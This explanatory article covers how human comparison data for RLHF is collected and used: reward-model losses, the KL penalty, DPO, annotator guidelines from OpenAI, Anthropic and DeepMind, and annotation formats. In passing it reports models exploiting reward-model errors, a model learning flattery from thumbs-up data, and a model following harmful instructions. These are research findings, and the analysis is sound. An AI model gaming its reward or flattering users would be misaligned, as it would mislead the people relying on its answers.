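# Collecting human comparison data for RLHF, including harmful and harmless response pairs

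## What is a human comparison, and how does a model learn from it?

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains a language model on people's judgments of its output. An annotator, a person who writes, compares or scores text for training, reads a prompt (the model's input) and two or more responses (the model's outputs), and records which response is better. Developers use these judgments to make chat assistants follow instructions and give useful answers. They also use them to reduce harmful output, often by having annotators compare a response that does or assists harm with one that does not.

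In *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (2020), Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues at OpenAI trained models to summarize Reddit posts. In one post, a twenty-year-old man asks for advice about his first ever date, which is the next day. He and a girl he met at a festival will cycle to the beach, where it will be too cool to swim. One model wrote that he is going to the beach with a girl he met a few days ago and wants to know what to bring and do. Another model's summary opens with "Going on my first ever date tomorrow, cycling to the beach", followed by a request for tips and a mention that he is nervous and excited. By the researchers' standard, the better summary is the one that more faithfully conveys the post to someone who will never read it.

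Suppose the annotator picks the second summary because the first leaves out that this is a first date. That choice is one comparison. The second summary becomes the preferred response and the first the rejected response. In its simplest form, the data doesn't include anything else, such as the annotator's reason or how close the decision was. Stiennon and colleagues released 64,832 comparisons of this kind.

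Researchers ask people to compare summaries because nobody has a formula for whether a summary is good, though a programmer can easily write a rule that checks whether it is short enough. ROUGE, a common automatic measure, counts the words that a summary shares with a reference summary written by a person. Researchers had long criticized it for tracking human judgment poorly, and Stiennon and colleagues found that training on human comparisons gave better summaries than training to raise ROUGE.

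Another option is to pay people to write good responses and train the model to imitate them, but judging is usually easier than writing. Many people who could not write a decent sonnet can tell which of two is worse, and Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023) note in *Direct Preference Optimization* that relative judgments are often easier to collect than expert examples. Stiennon and colleagues point out that the usual training objective for imitation does not distinguish an invented fact from a harmless choice between synonyms, since both depart from the text the person wrote. It also pushes the model to reproduce the poor examples along with the good ones.

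Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017) found in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* that it was much easier for people to compare consistently than to score consistently, which is a reason to ask annotators to compare responses instead of marking each one. Scores and rankings still have their uses.

### The three steps of RLHF

Before a language model learns from human comparisons, it learns during pretraining to predict the next token (a word or a piece of a word) in a very large body of text. The pretrained model has a great deal of knowledge but no particular tendency to use it helpfully. Given a question, it may answer or continue with more questions, since web pages contain both.

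*Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022) describes the best-known early method for training a model after pretraining. Ouyang, Wu and colleagues turned OpenAI's pretrained model GPT-3 into InstructGPT in three steps, with help from about 40 contractors.

1. Annotators wrote demonstrations, which are responses that serve as examples of the behaviour wanted. The researchers trained GPT-3 to imitate them. This is supervised fine-tuning (SFT), and it used about 13,000 prompts.
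2. Annotators judged responses from the resulting models on about 33,000 prompts, ranking several at a time, and each ranking breaks down into pairs. The researchers used the pairs to train a reward model, a second network that takes in a prompt and a response and puts out a single number. Some papers call it a preference model.
3. The researchers trained the SFT model further by reinforcement learning, on about 31,000 prompts with no human judgments attached. At this stage the model goes by the name of policy, because it is a rule for producing responses. The policy produces a response, the reward model scores it, and an algorithm called proximal policy optimization (PPO) adjusts the policy so that high-scoring responses become more likely.

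RLHF uses a reward model because people can't score all the responses needed to train a policy. In an earlier OpenAI project, *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (2019), Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues trained each policy with two million rounds of response and score, but had only 5,000 human judgments for their simpler tasks. The reward model learned from those judgments to score responses that no annotator had read.

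The reward model can also be much smaller than the policy. Ouyang and colleagues used a reward model with 6 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a network) even for a policy with 175 billion, partly to save computation and partly because training a larger reward model could be unstable. The second and third steps can repeat, with annotators judging responses from the improved policy, though most of the InstructGPT comparisons came from the SFT models.

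### From choices to scores

An annotator supplies a choice and the reward model has to supply a number. The link between them is the Bradley-Terry model, an assumption about how scores produce choices. If two responses to the same prompt have scores $r_1$ and $r_2$, the chance that an annotator picks the first is

$$P(1 \text{ beats } 2) = \frac{e^{r_1}}{e^{r_1}+e^{r_2}} = \frac{1}{1+e^{-(r_1-r_2)}} = \sigma(r_1-r_2)$$

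where $\sigma$, the logistic function, turns any number into a probability between 0 and 1. Equal scores give a chance of one half. The chess world's Elo ratings work the same way, as Christiano and colleagues remark: the gap between two players' ratings gives the odds of a win.

Training runs this in reverse. The choices are known, the scores are not, and the reward model's parameters shift until its scores make the recorded choices as probable as possible. For one comparison with preferred response $y_w$ and rejected response $y_l$ to a prompt $x$, the quantity to minimize is the loss

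$$L = -\log \sigma\big(r(x,y_w) - r(x,y_l)\big)$$

If a reward model currently scores the two beach summaries 1.2 and 0.2, the gap is 1 and the predicted chance of the first winning is $\sigma(1) = 0.731$. If the annotator chooses the first, the loss is $-\log 0.731 = 0.313$, and the update widens the gap with a gradient of size 0.269, the probability the model gave to the other outcome. If the annotator chooses the second, the loss is $-\log 0.269 = 1.313$, and the update narrows the gap with a gradient of size 0.731. A surprising judgment therefore moves the reward model almost three times as far as an expected one, even when the annotator made a mistake.

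The reward model has to infer the gap of 1 from annotators' choices. If 100 annotators judged the same pair and 73 picked the first summary, the loss over all 100 judgments would be lowest at a gap of $\log(73/27)$, or about 0.99. The amount of disagreement therefore carries information about how much better a response is. Few pairs get so many judgments (Ziegler and colleagues sent 5% of their questions to more than one annotator), so the model has to infer the size of a gap from similar pairs. If every judgment of a certain kind goes the same way, widening the gap always lowers the loss, so the formula sets no limit on it. Christiano and colleagues dealt with this by assuming that annotators answer at random 10% of the time, which caps the predicted chance of any win at 95%.

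These formulas use only the differences between scores. Adding 100 to both summaries' scores, making them 101.2 and 100.2, leaves the prediction at 0.731 and the losses unchanged. The scale therefore has no natural zero, but it does have a unit, since doubling both scores would double the gap and raise the predicted chance to 0.881. More generally, Rafailov and colleagues state that adding any amount that depends only on the prompt changes neither the predicted choices nor the policy that is best under the training objective.

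Researchers therefore pick a zero for convenience. Ouyang and colleagues shifted their scores so that the annotators' demonstrations averaged 0, and Stiennon and colleagues did the same with the summaries that Reddit users had written for their own posts. The shift adds no information beyond what the comparisons contain. A score of 3 for a poem and 1 for some tax advice still does not mean that the poem is the better response. Winning a comparison also does not make a response acceptable. If an annotator has to choose between two working recipes for a poison, the winner's score goes up, and the comparison does not record that a refusal would have beaten both.

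The Bradley-Terry model also assumes that odds multiply. If response A beats B at odds of 3 to 1, and B beats C at 2 to 1, then A must beat C at 6 to 1. If annotators prefer A to B, B to C, and C to A, no three scores can fit those preferences. The slides for RLHF Book's *Lecture 8* trace the idea of a single score to a theorem that John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern proved in 1947, which says that preferences meeting certain conditions, such as never forming a cycle, can be represented by one number per option. According to the slides, essentially none of the conditions hold in RLHF. People's preferences drift during the work, depend on framing, and have several dimensions that one number can't capture. This is a fair objection to treating the score as a measure of what people value, but a weaker one to using it as a predictor, because an approximation only has to be right often enough.

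### Keeping the policy near its starting point

The reward model's scores are then used to train the policy, but this training needs a limit. The reward model learned from a certain range of responses, and its scores for text far outside that range are little better than guesses. Without a limit, training tends to shift the policy toward responses that the reward model scores too highly, a problem that has been studied extensively. Ziegler and colleagues, who rewarded cheerful continuations of book passages, expected an unconstrained policy to produce incoherent text.

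The standard remedy is to charge the policy for moving away from the SFT model it started from, known in this role as the reference model and written $\pi_{\text{ref}}$. For each response, training maximizes

$$R(x,y) = r(x,y) - \beta \log \frac{\pi(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)}$$

Here $\pi(y\mid x)$ is the probability that the policy gives response $y$ to prompt $x$, and $\beta$ sets the strength of the penalty. Averaged over the policy's own responses, the logarithm is the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence, a standard measure of how much one probability distribution differs from another, so the whole term is usually called the KL penalty. With $\beta$ at 0.1, a response that has become 20 times as likely as it was under the reference model gets a penalty of $0.1 \times \log 20$, or about 0.30. The summary with a score of 1.2 would then be worth 0.90, still well above 0.2, so training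 would continue to favour it. If the same increase in likelihood raised the score by only 0.1, the penalty would outweigh the gain.

Stiennon and colleagues give two reasons for the penalty. It discourages the policy from collapsing onto one kind of high-scoring response, and it keeps the policy's output close to the responses the reward model was trained on. Ziegler and colleagues relied on it for a third purpose, keeping the continuations coherent and on topic, because their annotators judged only style. When annotators do not judge a quality, the policy has to inherit it from the model it started from.

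### Training on comparisons without a reward model

Reinforcement learning is awkward to run because the policy must keep generating new text during training while the reward model and the reference model run alongside it, and the process can be unstable. Rafailov and colleagues showed that a simpler method, which they called direct preference optimization (DPO), can optimize the same objective.

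Their argument starts from a known result. For any set of scores, the policy that does best under the KL penalty is

$$\pi^*(y\mid x) = \frac{1}{Z(x)}\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)\, e^{\,r(x,y)/\beta}$$

In words: take the reference model's probability for each response, multiply it by a factor that grows with the score, and rescale so that the probabilities add up to one. The rescaling factor $Z(x)$ is a sum over every possible response, which is far too expensive to compute, so the formula looks useless in practice. But it can be turned around to give the score in terms of the policy:

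$$r(x,y) = \beta \log \frac{\pi^*(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)} + \beta \log Z(x)$$

The troublesome term now depends on the prompt alone, and the Bradley-Terry model uses only the difference between two scores for the same prompt. So it cancels. What remains can serve as a score in its own right, with the policy in training, $\pi$, in place of the ideal one:

$$s(x,y) = \beta \log \frac{\pi(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)}$$

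Putting this score into the reward-model loss gives the DPO loss:

$$L_{\text{DPO}} = -\log \sigma\big(s(x,y_w) - s(x,y_l)\big)$$

This is the earlier loss with the score redefined as $\beta$ times the logarithm of how many times more likely the response has become since training began. At the start of training, both scores are 0 and the loss is $\log 2$, or 0.693. If training doubles the probability of the preferred response and halves that of the rejected one, then with $\beta$ at 0.1 the gap is 0.139 and the loss falls to 0.626. To reach a gap of 1, as in the worked case above, the preferred response's probability would have to grow about 22,000 times relative to the rejected one's. Because the probability of a response is the product of its tokens' probabilities, raising each of 100 tokens in the preferred response by about 10.5% is enough.

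As before, the DPO loss depends only on the gap between the two responses, so it can fall even when the preferred response becomes less likely, as long as the rejected one's probability drops faster. The probability that both responses lose moves to other text, possibly text that no annotator compared.

Both methods start from the same record of prompt, preferred response and rejected response. Training with a reward model also requires prompts without judgments, and comparisons broad enough for the scores to remain reliable on whatever the policy produces later. DPO uses no extra prompts or fresh responses, so it learns about good and bad behaviour only from the existing pairs. Its derivation assumes that those pairs came from the reference model. If they came from another model, as in most public datasets, Rafailov and colleagues suggest first fine-tuning the reference model on the preferred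 responses to bring it closer to the data. In their experiments with models of up to 6 billion parameters, DPO matched or beat PPO at sentiment control, summarization and single-turn dialogue.

### From paired comparisons to chat assistants

The statistics behind learning from comparisons are much older than language models. Psychologists were measuring attitudes with paired comparisons in the 1920s, and in 1952 Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published a model in *Biometrika* for ranking items from such comparisons. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025) describes RLHF as bringing together ideas from economics, philosophy and optimal control.

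Christiano and colleagues, at OpenAI and DeepMind, applied the idea to large neural networks. They showed annotators pairs of one- to two-second video clips of a simulated robot or an Atari game and asked them to select the clip "in which better things happen". Annotators could choose left, right, "tie" or "can't tell". The researchers counted a tie as half a win for each clip and discarded pairs that annotators could not judge. Annotators took three to five seconds per answer on average.

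On eight simulated robotics tasks, a system trained on 700 comparisons per task nearly matched ordinary reinforcement learning with access to the true reward. Seven Atari games were harder. With 5,500 comparisons, the system learned a good deal on most of them, but it never got past the first level of Q*bert, perhaps because short clips of that game are confusing. In the driving game Enduro, it outperformed a standard algorithm trained on the real score, because annotators gave credit for closing in on other cars, while the score counts only overtaking them. The researchers also taught a one-legged robot to do repeated backflips, a task with no score, using 900 comparisons that they made themselves in under an hour. It would have been hard to write a reward for a good backflip, and even harder to demonstrate one by controlling the robot's joints.

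When the researchers collected all the comparisons at the start of training, the reward model captured only part of the goal. In Pong, this sometimes produced a player that learned to avoid losing points but not to score them, so the rallies went on endlessly.

Ziegler and colleagues applied the method to text two years later, using a version of GPT-2 with 774 million parameters. Annotators picked the best of four continuations. After the model was trained on 5,000 such choices about style, people preferred its text to the untuned model's 86% of the time. Training on summaries used 60,000 choices and worked less well. The model mostly copied whole sentences from the source, which annotators liked, possibly because copied sentences are quick to check.

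The study of Reddit summaries followed in 2020, with larger models and closer supervision of the annotators. Stiennon and colleagues measured how often people preferred each model's summaries to the ones the original posters had written. A 1.3-billion-parameter model trained on comparisons won 61% of the time, while a model ten times its size, trained only to imitate human summaries, won 43%. Part of the advantage came from the comparison-trained models writing longer summaries. Correcting for length lowered their win rate by about 5%, but the 6.7-billion-parameter version still won about 65% of the time.

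InstructGPT extended the result from one task to nearly anything customers typed. Annotators preferred the responses of a 1.3-billion-parameter InstructGPT to those of the original GPT-3, which had 175 billion parameters. At equal size, they preferred InstructGPT 85% of the time, and 71% of the time when GPT-3's prompt included worked examples. Those figures mix the effect of the demonstrations with that of the comparisons. InstructGPT's win rate against a 175-billion-parameter model trained with SFT alone, which Ouyang and colleagues report as 73%, is a better guide to what the comparisons added. Annotators who had produced none of the training data favoured InstructGPT over GPT-3 at about the same rate as those who had. Ouyang and colleagues note that they fitted the model to the stated preferences of a particular group, mostly their annotators and themselves, working from instructions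 that OpenAI had written.

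## What are annotators told about good behaviour?

Annotators' instructions can be very short. When Ziegler and colleagues wanted cheerful story continuations, they asked annotators to choose "the most positive and happy continuation". They also told them to consider the mood of the characters, the narrator and the events, and to treat sexually explicit or offensive text as strongly negative even if its attitude is positive. The instructions for judging summaries were about as long.

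A few lines of instructions can't cover every close case, so the researchers also gave annotators about 50 comparisons that the researchers had labelled. They point out that the written instructions therefore "do not completely define the task". Examples can convey a standard that nobody has put into words, but annotators have to infer why one continuation was preferred.

The trained models reflected both what the instructions covered and what they omitted. In one run, a bug reversed the sign of the reward, so the policy learned to produce what annotators liked least. Annotators had been told to rate explicit text low, so the policy soon wrote only explicit text, even when the opening was innocent. The researchers were asleep at the time and noticed only when training had finished. They had also told annotators to penalize inaccuracy but had not asked them to penalize copying, which is consistent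 with the summary model's habit of copying.

Longer guidelines can close some of these gaps. Developers can also have people write demonstrations, let annotators edit a model's responses, or split good behaviour into a list of rules. Most projects combine several of these methods and differ mainly in how much they leave to the annotators' judgment.

### The InstructGPT guidelines

OpenAI's customers could type almost anything, so Ouyang and colleagues needed guidelines for a much broader task than cheerful stories. Annotators had to infer from the prompt alone what a stranger wanted, and skip prompts that were too unclear. The researchers published an excerpt from the guidelines for their final evaluations, which defines three aims:

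- A *helpful* response follows the user's intention and helps them solve their task. It answers the question they meant to ask, even if they worded it badly. It doesn't ramble, and it doesn't assume that "football" means American football.
- A *truthful* response contains accurate information and doesn't mislead. If a user asks why Hillary Clinton went to jail, the response should correct the premise. Replying that the reason is unclear is not enough.
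- A *harmless* response doesn't cause physical, psychological or social harm to people. It also doesn't damage property, the environment, or the institutions and resources that human wellbeing depends on. Abusive language, bad real-world advice and the promotion of illegal activity all count against a response, as does sexual or violent content that the user didn't ask for.

These aims can conflict, for example when the fullest response also contains an error. For most tasks, annotators were supposed to favour the more truthful and harmless response. A more helpful response could beat a safer one only if three conditions held together:

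1. It was much more helpful.
2. It was only slightly less truthful or harmless.
3. The task did not seem to belong to a high-stakes domain, such as loan applications, therapy, or medical or legal advice.

Suppose a user asks for ten ideas for a birthday party. One response has ten good ideas but gives the wrong year a party game was invented. The other has two dull ideas and no errors. Annotators should prefer the first response, because it is far more useful and the mistake hardly matters. If the user had asked for help with a loan application, an equally small mistake would have ruled out the exception.

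When two responses were about equally helpful but flawed in different ways, annotators had to judge which was more likely to harm the end user, and mark a tie if they couldn't tell. For borderline cases, they had the simpler task of choosing the response they would rather receive from a customer assistant who was trying to help them. Most people can make that choice from experience, but it ties good behaviour to one job, and a novelist or a security researcher might want something different from what a customer assistant would provide.

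The excerpt is a poor guide to the training data, because during training annotators instead put helpfulness to the user above truthfulness and harmlessness. The researchers write that they really care about truthfulness and harmlessness, but putting safety first would have meant teaching the model to refuse some requests, which they left to later work. They expected different applications to need different refusals, and they worried that the model would refuse innocuous requests too. The resulting model usually followed instructions even when this could lead to harm. When the researchers told it to be as biased as possible, it produced more toxic text than a GPT-3 model of the same size.

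Early in the project, annotators also marked whether a response was "potentially harmful". The researchers dropped this label because it required too much guessing about how someone would use the text. A page of insults is harmful if a public chatbot sends it to a customer, but it may be useful to a developer training a filter to detect insults. Annotators instead answered narrower yes-or-no questions, such as whether a response contained violent content, denigrated a protected class, or would be inappropriate for a customer assistant.

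Annotators can also follow an instruction too closely. The researchers had asked them to reward humility about what the model knows, and suspect that this is partly why InstructGPT hedged on easy questions. When asked what happens if you fire a cannonball directly at a pumpkin at high speed, the model answered that there was no way to predict the result accurately, then listed the factors involved.

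### Choosing annotators and having them write

Guidelines that rely on "best judgment" depend heavily on who is judging, so Ouyang and colleagues screened candidates in four ways. Candidates flagged sensitive text, meaning anything likely to cause strong negative feelings, and ranked several responses by quality. The researchers looked for about 75% agreement with their own answers on both tasks. Candidates also wrote responses to sensitive prompts, and the researchers graded the responses on a seven-point scale, with a cutoff of about 6. Finally, candidates named the topics and cultural groups for which they felt able to recognize sensitive speech. OpenAI could not legally hire by demographic group, so it used this question to assemble a team that covered many areas. The cutoffs were soft, and the researchers describe the final choice as subjective.

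Apart from the self-assessment, these tests measure how closely a candidate's judgment matches the researchers'. Screening therefore helps the guidelines align the data with the researchers' judgment, because it excludes people who would have read the guidelines differently. Once hired, annotators went through training and could ask about difficult cases in a shared chat room. The researchers also revised the guidelines when annotators found them confusing or inconsistent.

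The same team wrote the demonstrations for supervised fine-tuning. A demonstration shows the length, tone and layout of a response, including details that no guideline mentions. For the first InstructGPT models, annotators also had to write the prompts, because customers rarely gave the original GPT-3 plain instructions. They made up tasks, wrote instructions with several worked examples, and wrote prompts based on the uses people had described when applying for access to OpenAI's models.

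### Leaving the definitions to annotators

Anthropic took a looser approach in the same year. In *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Bai, Jones and colleagues (2022) did not aim to define "helpful" and "harmless", and mostly let annotators interpret the words as they saw fit. They expected human feedback to be most valuable where people's intuitions are easy to elicit but hard to formalize, and a detailed definition would get in the way of those intuitions. They also hoped that a large, varied dataset would be as valuable as a smaller one with stricter checks.

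Annotators held conversations with the model and chose between two responses at each turn. The researchers checked the annotators' writing instead of their labels, because writing was easier to assess and they conjectured that people who wrote well and had interesting conversations would also be better judges. About 20 people had produced roughly 80% of the data, so the researchers could read samples from each and keep working with the best.

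The usual alternative is to compare annotators' choices with "gold" labels, answers that researchers have agreed on beforehand. This worked poorly for open-ended conversations, because the better a conversation was, the harder it became to choose between the responses. Annotators who took on difficult topics therefore often got lower agreement scores. The researchers also considered judging annotators by how well they reviewed other people's conversations, but the results didn't match their own spot-checks well. However, the labels don't give much support to their conjecture about good writers, because when the researchers later compared choices, they agreed with their annotators less often than researchers had in similar projects.

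Annotators in the helpfulness task did get some direction. Bai and colleagues told them that "lying isn't helpful" and that they should reward only responses that were honest as well as helpful. A page of longer instructions compared the assistant to a friend or an expert on the subject, and asked that it politely refuse highly inappropriate requests. It also went through sample responses. In one example, a user asks what flights from Dallas to Atlanta cost:

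- A price of $317 for October 8th is a terrible response, because the model couldn't know the price, today's date or when the user wants to fly.
- Replying that it can't search the internet, and so can't help, is good.
- Admitting this and adding that such tickets probably cost a few hundred dollars is better still.

In another example, a user wants to introduce a new dog to a cat. The page warns annotators about an invented website, an invented statistic about 70% of pet owners, and the model's claim to have a son named Cody who is good with animals.

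Annotators who read this page were less free to define helpfulness than the paper's introduction suggests, but they did not always follow its advice. The page warns that the model will often make up websites, yet according to the researchers, annotators often preferred responses with links that didn't work. People who are told to reward honesty may still lack the time or inclination to check facts. For harmlessness, annotators had a separate group of conversations in which they provoked the model and picked the worse response.

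Late in the project, some annotators could also edit one of the two responses. The researchers assumed that the edit was an improvement, so they stored it as the preferred response and the original as the rejected one. These pairs made up less than 10% of the data from that phase. An edit combines a demonstration with a comparison, and it shows more precisely what was wrong than a choice between two unrelated responses. Ziegler and colleagues had suggested asking for corrections for a related reason. Two people may disagree about which flaw in a summary is worst but still agree that both flaws are real.

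### Splitting good behaviour into rules

DeepMind divided the judgment into smaller questions. In *Improving alignment of dialogue agents via targeted human judgements*, Glaese, McAleese and colleagues (2022) trained a question-answering chatbot called Sparrow with a list of 23 rules. Some rules concern harm, such as not making threats or using stereotypes. Others concern accuracy or usefulness, such as not claiming to take actions in the real world, staying on topic and avoiding repetition.

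The researchers kept each rule short and self-contained, so an annotator could apply it without having read the others. Their starting model rarely produced harmful text unless provoked, so they had few failures to learn from. They based the harm rules on existing research into harmful language, and consulted a legal expert on medical, legal and financial advice.

An annotator saw one rule, tried to get Sparrow to break it, and then rated whether it had, on a five-point scale from "definitely break" to "definitely follow". In a separate task, annotators picked the best of several responses. The researchers trained a separate reward model on each kind of judgment and used the sum of the models' scores to train Sparrow. Before starting, annotators did five to ten practice tasks with the correct answers explained, and the researchers kept data only from those who passed at least 75% of the comprehension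 checks.

Glaese and colleagues collected 1,078 conversations to test whether specific rules were useful. In about half, annotators tried to make the model break one specific rule. In the rest, they had a general rule against harmful statements, with the specific rules listed as examples. Other annotators then judged every conversation against every rule. They agreed more about whether a conversation broke any specific harm rule than about whether it was harmful in general (0.53 against 0.37, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement). Specific rules also led annotators to test for problems they would otherwise have missed. Annotators with only the general rule seldom tried to get financial advice from the model, even though it was one of the listed examples.

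The rules also helped automatic detection. Given one conversation that broke a rule and one that didn't, a classifier that received each rule in words ranked the rule-breaking conversation higher 85% of the time. A classifier that learned only "safe" and "unsafe" from the same data did so 77% of the time. The two classifiers also differed in other ways, so the wording of the rules may not account for the whole gap.

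A list of rules will always miss some harms. At least 19 of 566 conversations that tested the general rule contained harms that no specific rule covered. Other harms appear only across many responses. Sparrow could follow the rule against stereotypes in every conversation and still rarely mention women when users ask about notable scientists.

### One request under two sets of guidelines

Suppose a user asks, "Can I run with a swollen knee?" This could be a general question or a request for advice about the user's own knee. Response A says no and recommends a few days' rest, ice for up to twenty minutes at a time, and ibuprofen for the pain. Response B explains that swelling often means irritation or injury, that running can make an injury worse, and that a doctor could say whether it is safe in this case.

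An InstructGPT annotator labelling training data would probably choose A, since helpfulness came first and A tells the user what to do. Sparrow's medical rule prohibits medical advice, recommends suggesting a doctor instead, and allows general discussion of medicine, so an annotator applying it would probably mark A as breaking the rule and B as following it. If a developer turned these two judgments into comparisons, the same pair of responses would have opposite preference labels in the two datasets. DeepMind's own system would keep both considerations, because A could still be chosen as the best response in a separate task while losing points for breaking the rule.

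The case is harder under the guidelines for OpenAI's final evaluations. Medical advice is a high-stakes domain, so the annotator can't prefer A for being much more helpful and only slightly less safe, and has to decide whether A is less safe at all. Ibuprofen is risky for some people, including those with stomach ulcers or kidney disease, and the user hasn't mentioned their health. An annotator would choose B if they thought of these risks, and A otherwise.

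### Guidelines in 2026

Recent guidelines can be far more detailed. *Learning Query-Specific Rubrics from Human Preferences for DeepResearch Report Generation* (Lv, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) reproduces in full the guidelines for annotators who compared long research reports written by AI systems. The 16 annotators all had at least a master's degree. Before starting, each had to match the researchers' gold labels on at least 80% of 20 practice pairs, then discuss the results with the lead annotator. Gold labels were more practical here than in Anthropic's project because everyone could judge the same fixed pairs.

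Annotators compared the reports on four criteria: whether a report answered the question, how useful it was, how completely it covered the topic, and how coherent it was. The researchers set no fixed weights because they wanted the data to capture how people trade these qualities off from one question to the next. However, they told annotators that when the criteria conflicted, answering the question came first, then usefulness, completeness and coherence. This partly defeats the purpose of leaving out weights, since those conflicts are the cases that would show how people make the trade-off.

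Much of the guidance is about how to read the reports. Annotators noted what the question required, then read both reports in full before comparing them side by side. The researchers recommended spending 10 to 15 minutes per pair and flagged any judgment that took less than three minutes. They warned annotators not to reward length, elaborate formatting or the number of citations for their own sake. Annotators had to choose a winner and explain the choice in one to three sentences, which the researchers used for auditing but not for training. Gold pairs made up 5% of every later batch, and anyone whose accuracy on them fell below 80% had to stop and retrain.

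None of the four criteria is about harm, and truthfulness counts mainly as part of usefulness, which includes basing claims on evidence. These criteria may have been enough for research reports, since human reviewers and a model had already removed reports with evident factual errors. But if a developer reused the guidelines for a general chatbot, they would give annotators no reason to prefer a refusal over thorough, coherent instructions for something dangerous.

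### Published behaviour documents

Some companies now publish long descriptions of how their models should behave. OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) describes one of these, the Model Spec, as the company's formal framework for model behaviour. According to RTInsights' *OpenAI's New Guidelines for Reinforcement Learning and Fine-tuning*, OpenAI based parts of the first version on documentation it was already using for RLHF, and intended the Spec to guide the researchers and annotators who create RLHF data. At that point, OpenAI had not yet used the Spec in its published form. It later put a revised version in the public domain, so other developers can adapt it for their own annotators.

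Anthropic's counterpart is written mainly for its model, Claude. *Claude's Constitution* (Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues, 2026) describes the values and behaviour that Anthropic wants from Claude, and lists several Claude models among its authors. Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues write that the document plays a crucial role in training. Fortune (2026) reports that Claude uses the document's principles to critique and revise its own responses, work an annotator might otherwise do.

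An Anthropic spokesperson told Fortune that models need to understand the reasons for the behaviour expected of them, so that they can apply broad principles in new situations "rather than mechanically follow specific rules". This is almost the reverse of the reasoning behind Sparrow's list, but DeepMind was writing for people rather than models. It needed rules that they could learn quickly and apply consistently, and its experiment suggests that specific rules help with that. A reader who knew the reasons behind the rules might do better with the harms that the rules failed to cover.

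A behaviour document also can't fully replace guidelines for comparisons. It mostly describes good responses, but annotators often have to choose between two flawed ones. They need to know how much inaccuracy to accept in a more useful response, or whether to prefer a sparse report that answers the question over a complete one that doesn't.

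## Should annotators choose, rank or score?

Annotators who agree completely about four responses can still produce very different data, depending on whether they pick a winner, rank all four or score each one. Developers choose the format before the work starts, and it is expensive to recover information that annotators never recorded.

Suppose a user asks how to get red wine out of a wool jumper, and a model produces four responses:

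- **A** recommends blotting the stain, rinsing with cold water, washing with wool detergent and drying the jumper flat.
- **B** gives the same advice after two paragraphs about the chemistry of wine.
- **C** only suggests a dry cleaner.
- **D** recommends soaking the jumper in bleach and ammonia, which would ruin the wool and give off toxic gas.

An annotator might think response A is slightly better than B, B is slightly better than C, and D is far worse than the rest. Choosing, ranking and scoring each capture a different part of that opinion.

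| Format | What the annotator records | What goes missing | What training can use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Choice between A and B | A is better | How much better, and whether either is acceptable | One pair |
| Best of four | A is best | The order of B, C and D | Three pairs, or one four-way choice |
| Full ranking | A, B, C, D | The size of each gap | Six pairs, or the whole order |
| Strength of preference | A is slightly better than B | Whether either is acceptable | One pair with a weight or margin |
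| Score from 1 to 5 | 5, 4, 4, 1 | The order of B and C | Four target scores, or five pairs |
| Thumbs up or down on D | Thumbs down | How bad D is, and what would be better | One good-or-bad label |

Ziegler and colleagues had annotators choose the best of four responses because they then had to read and understand each prompt only once to judge all four. That saves a lot of time when the prompt is a long article. But the format doesn't record how harmful the rejected responses are, so the dry cleaner response and the toxic gas response are both recorded only as worse than A.

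Thumbs up or down feedback is even cheaper to collect, and Lambert describes it as one of the most common ways to collect feedback on released models. The user rates a single response, so there is no pair to train on. Methods such as Kahneman-Tversky Optimization (KTO) can use these single labels. KTO gives each response the same kind of score as DPO, but compares it with a shared reference point instead of another response. A thumbs-down on D would make D less likely without indicating what should replace it. Thumbs-up data can teach a model to flatter its users.

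### Ranking four to nine responses

Ouyang and colleagues collected full rankings for InstructGPT. Annotators first judged each response separately, giving it an overall quality score from 1 to 7 and answering the yes-or-no questions about its content. They then ranked all the responses to that prompt, of which there were between four and nine. A ranking of $K$ responses gives $K(K-1)/2$ pairs, so each ranking produced between 6 and 36 comparisons.

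Those 36 comparisons hold much less information than 36 separate judgments would. Nine responses can be ordered in 362,880 ways, so a ranking without ties carries at most 18.5 bits, while 36 independent choices could carry 36. The errors are also correlated, because an annotator who overlooks a mistake in one response and ranks that response too high will get several of its eight comparisons wrong.

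When the researchers shuffled all the comparisons into one dataset, each response could appear in as many as eight updates, and the reward model overfitted after a single pass through the data, fitting the training comparisons at the expense of accuracy on new ones.

The researchers solved this by treating all the comparisons from one prompt as a single batch element, so that they contributed to the same update. The loss for a prompt is the average over its pairs:

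$$L = -\frac{1}{\binom{K}{2}} \sum_{(w,l)} \log \sigma\big(r(x,y_w) - r(x,y_l)\big)$$

Here $\binom{K}{2}$ is the number of pairs. Without the averaging, a prompt with nine responses would count six times as much as a prompt with four. The change also saved computation, because the reward model processed each response only once. It made the model much more accurate on comparisons held back from training. Each batch contained 64 prompts and up to 2,304 comparisons.

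Suppose the reward model gives the four wine responses scores of 2, 1, 0 and −1. The three pairs of neighbours (A and B, B and C, C and D) each have a gap of 1 and a loss of 0.313. A and D have a gap of 3 and a loss of only 0.049. Averaged over all six pairs, the loss is 0.207, and about three quarters of it comes from the neighbours. Once the scores are roughly in order, the model therefore learns mostly from the pairs in a ranking whose scores are close.

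### Treating the ranking as one event

The Plackett-Luce model, named after the statistician Robin Plackett and the psychologist Duncan Luce, gives a probability for the whole order instead of splitting it into pairs. It assumes that the annotator picks the best response, then the best of those left, and so on. At each step, the chance of picking a response is its exponentiated score divided by the total for the responses still available:

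$$P(A \succ B \succ C \succ D) = \frac{e^{r_A}}{e^{r_A}+e^{r_B}+e^{r_C}+e^{r_D}} \times \frac{e^{r_B}}{e^{r_B}+e^{r_C}+e^{r_D}} \times \frac{e^{r_C}}{e^{r_C}+e^{r_D}}$$

With the scores above, the three fractions are 0.644, 0.665 and 0.731. Their product is 0.313, so the model gives this exact order a 31% probability, and the loss is $-\log 0.313$, or 1.16. With two responses, the formula reduces to the Bradley-Terry model. Ziegler and colleagues used the first fraction alone as the probability of a best-of-four choice.

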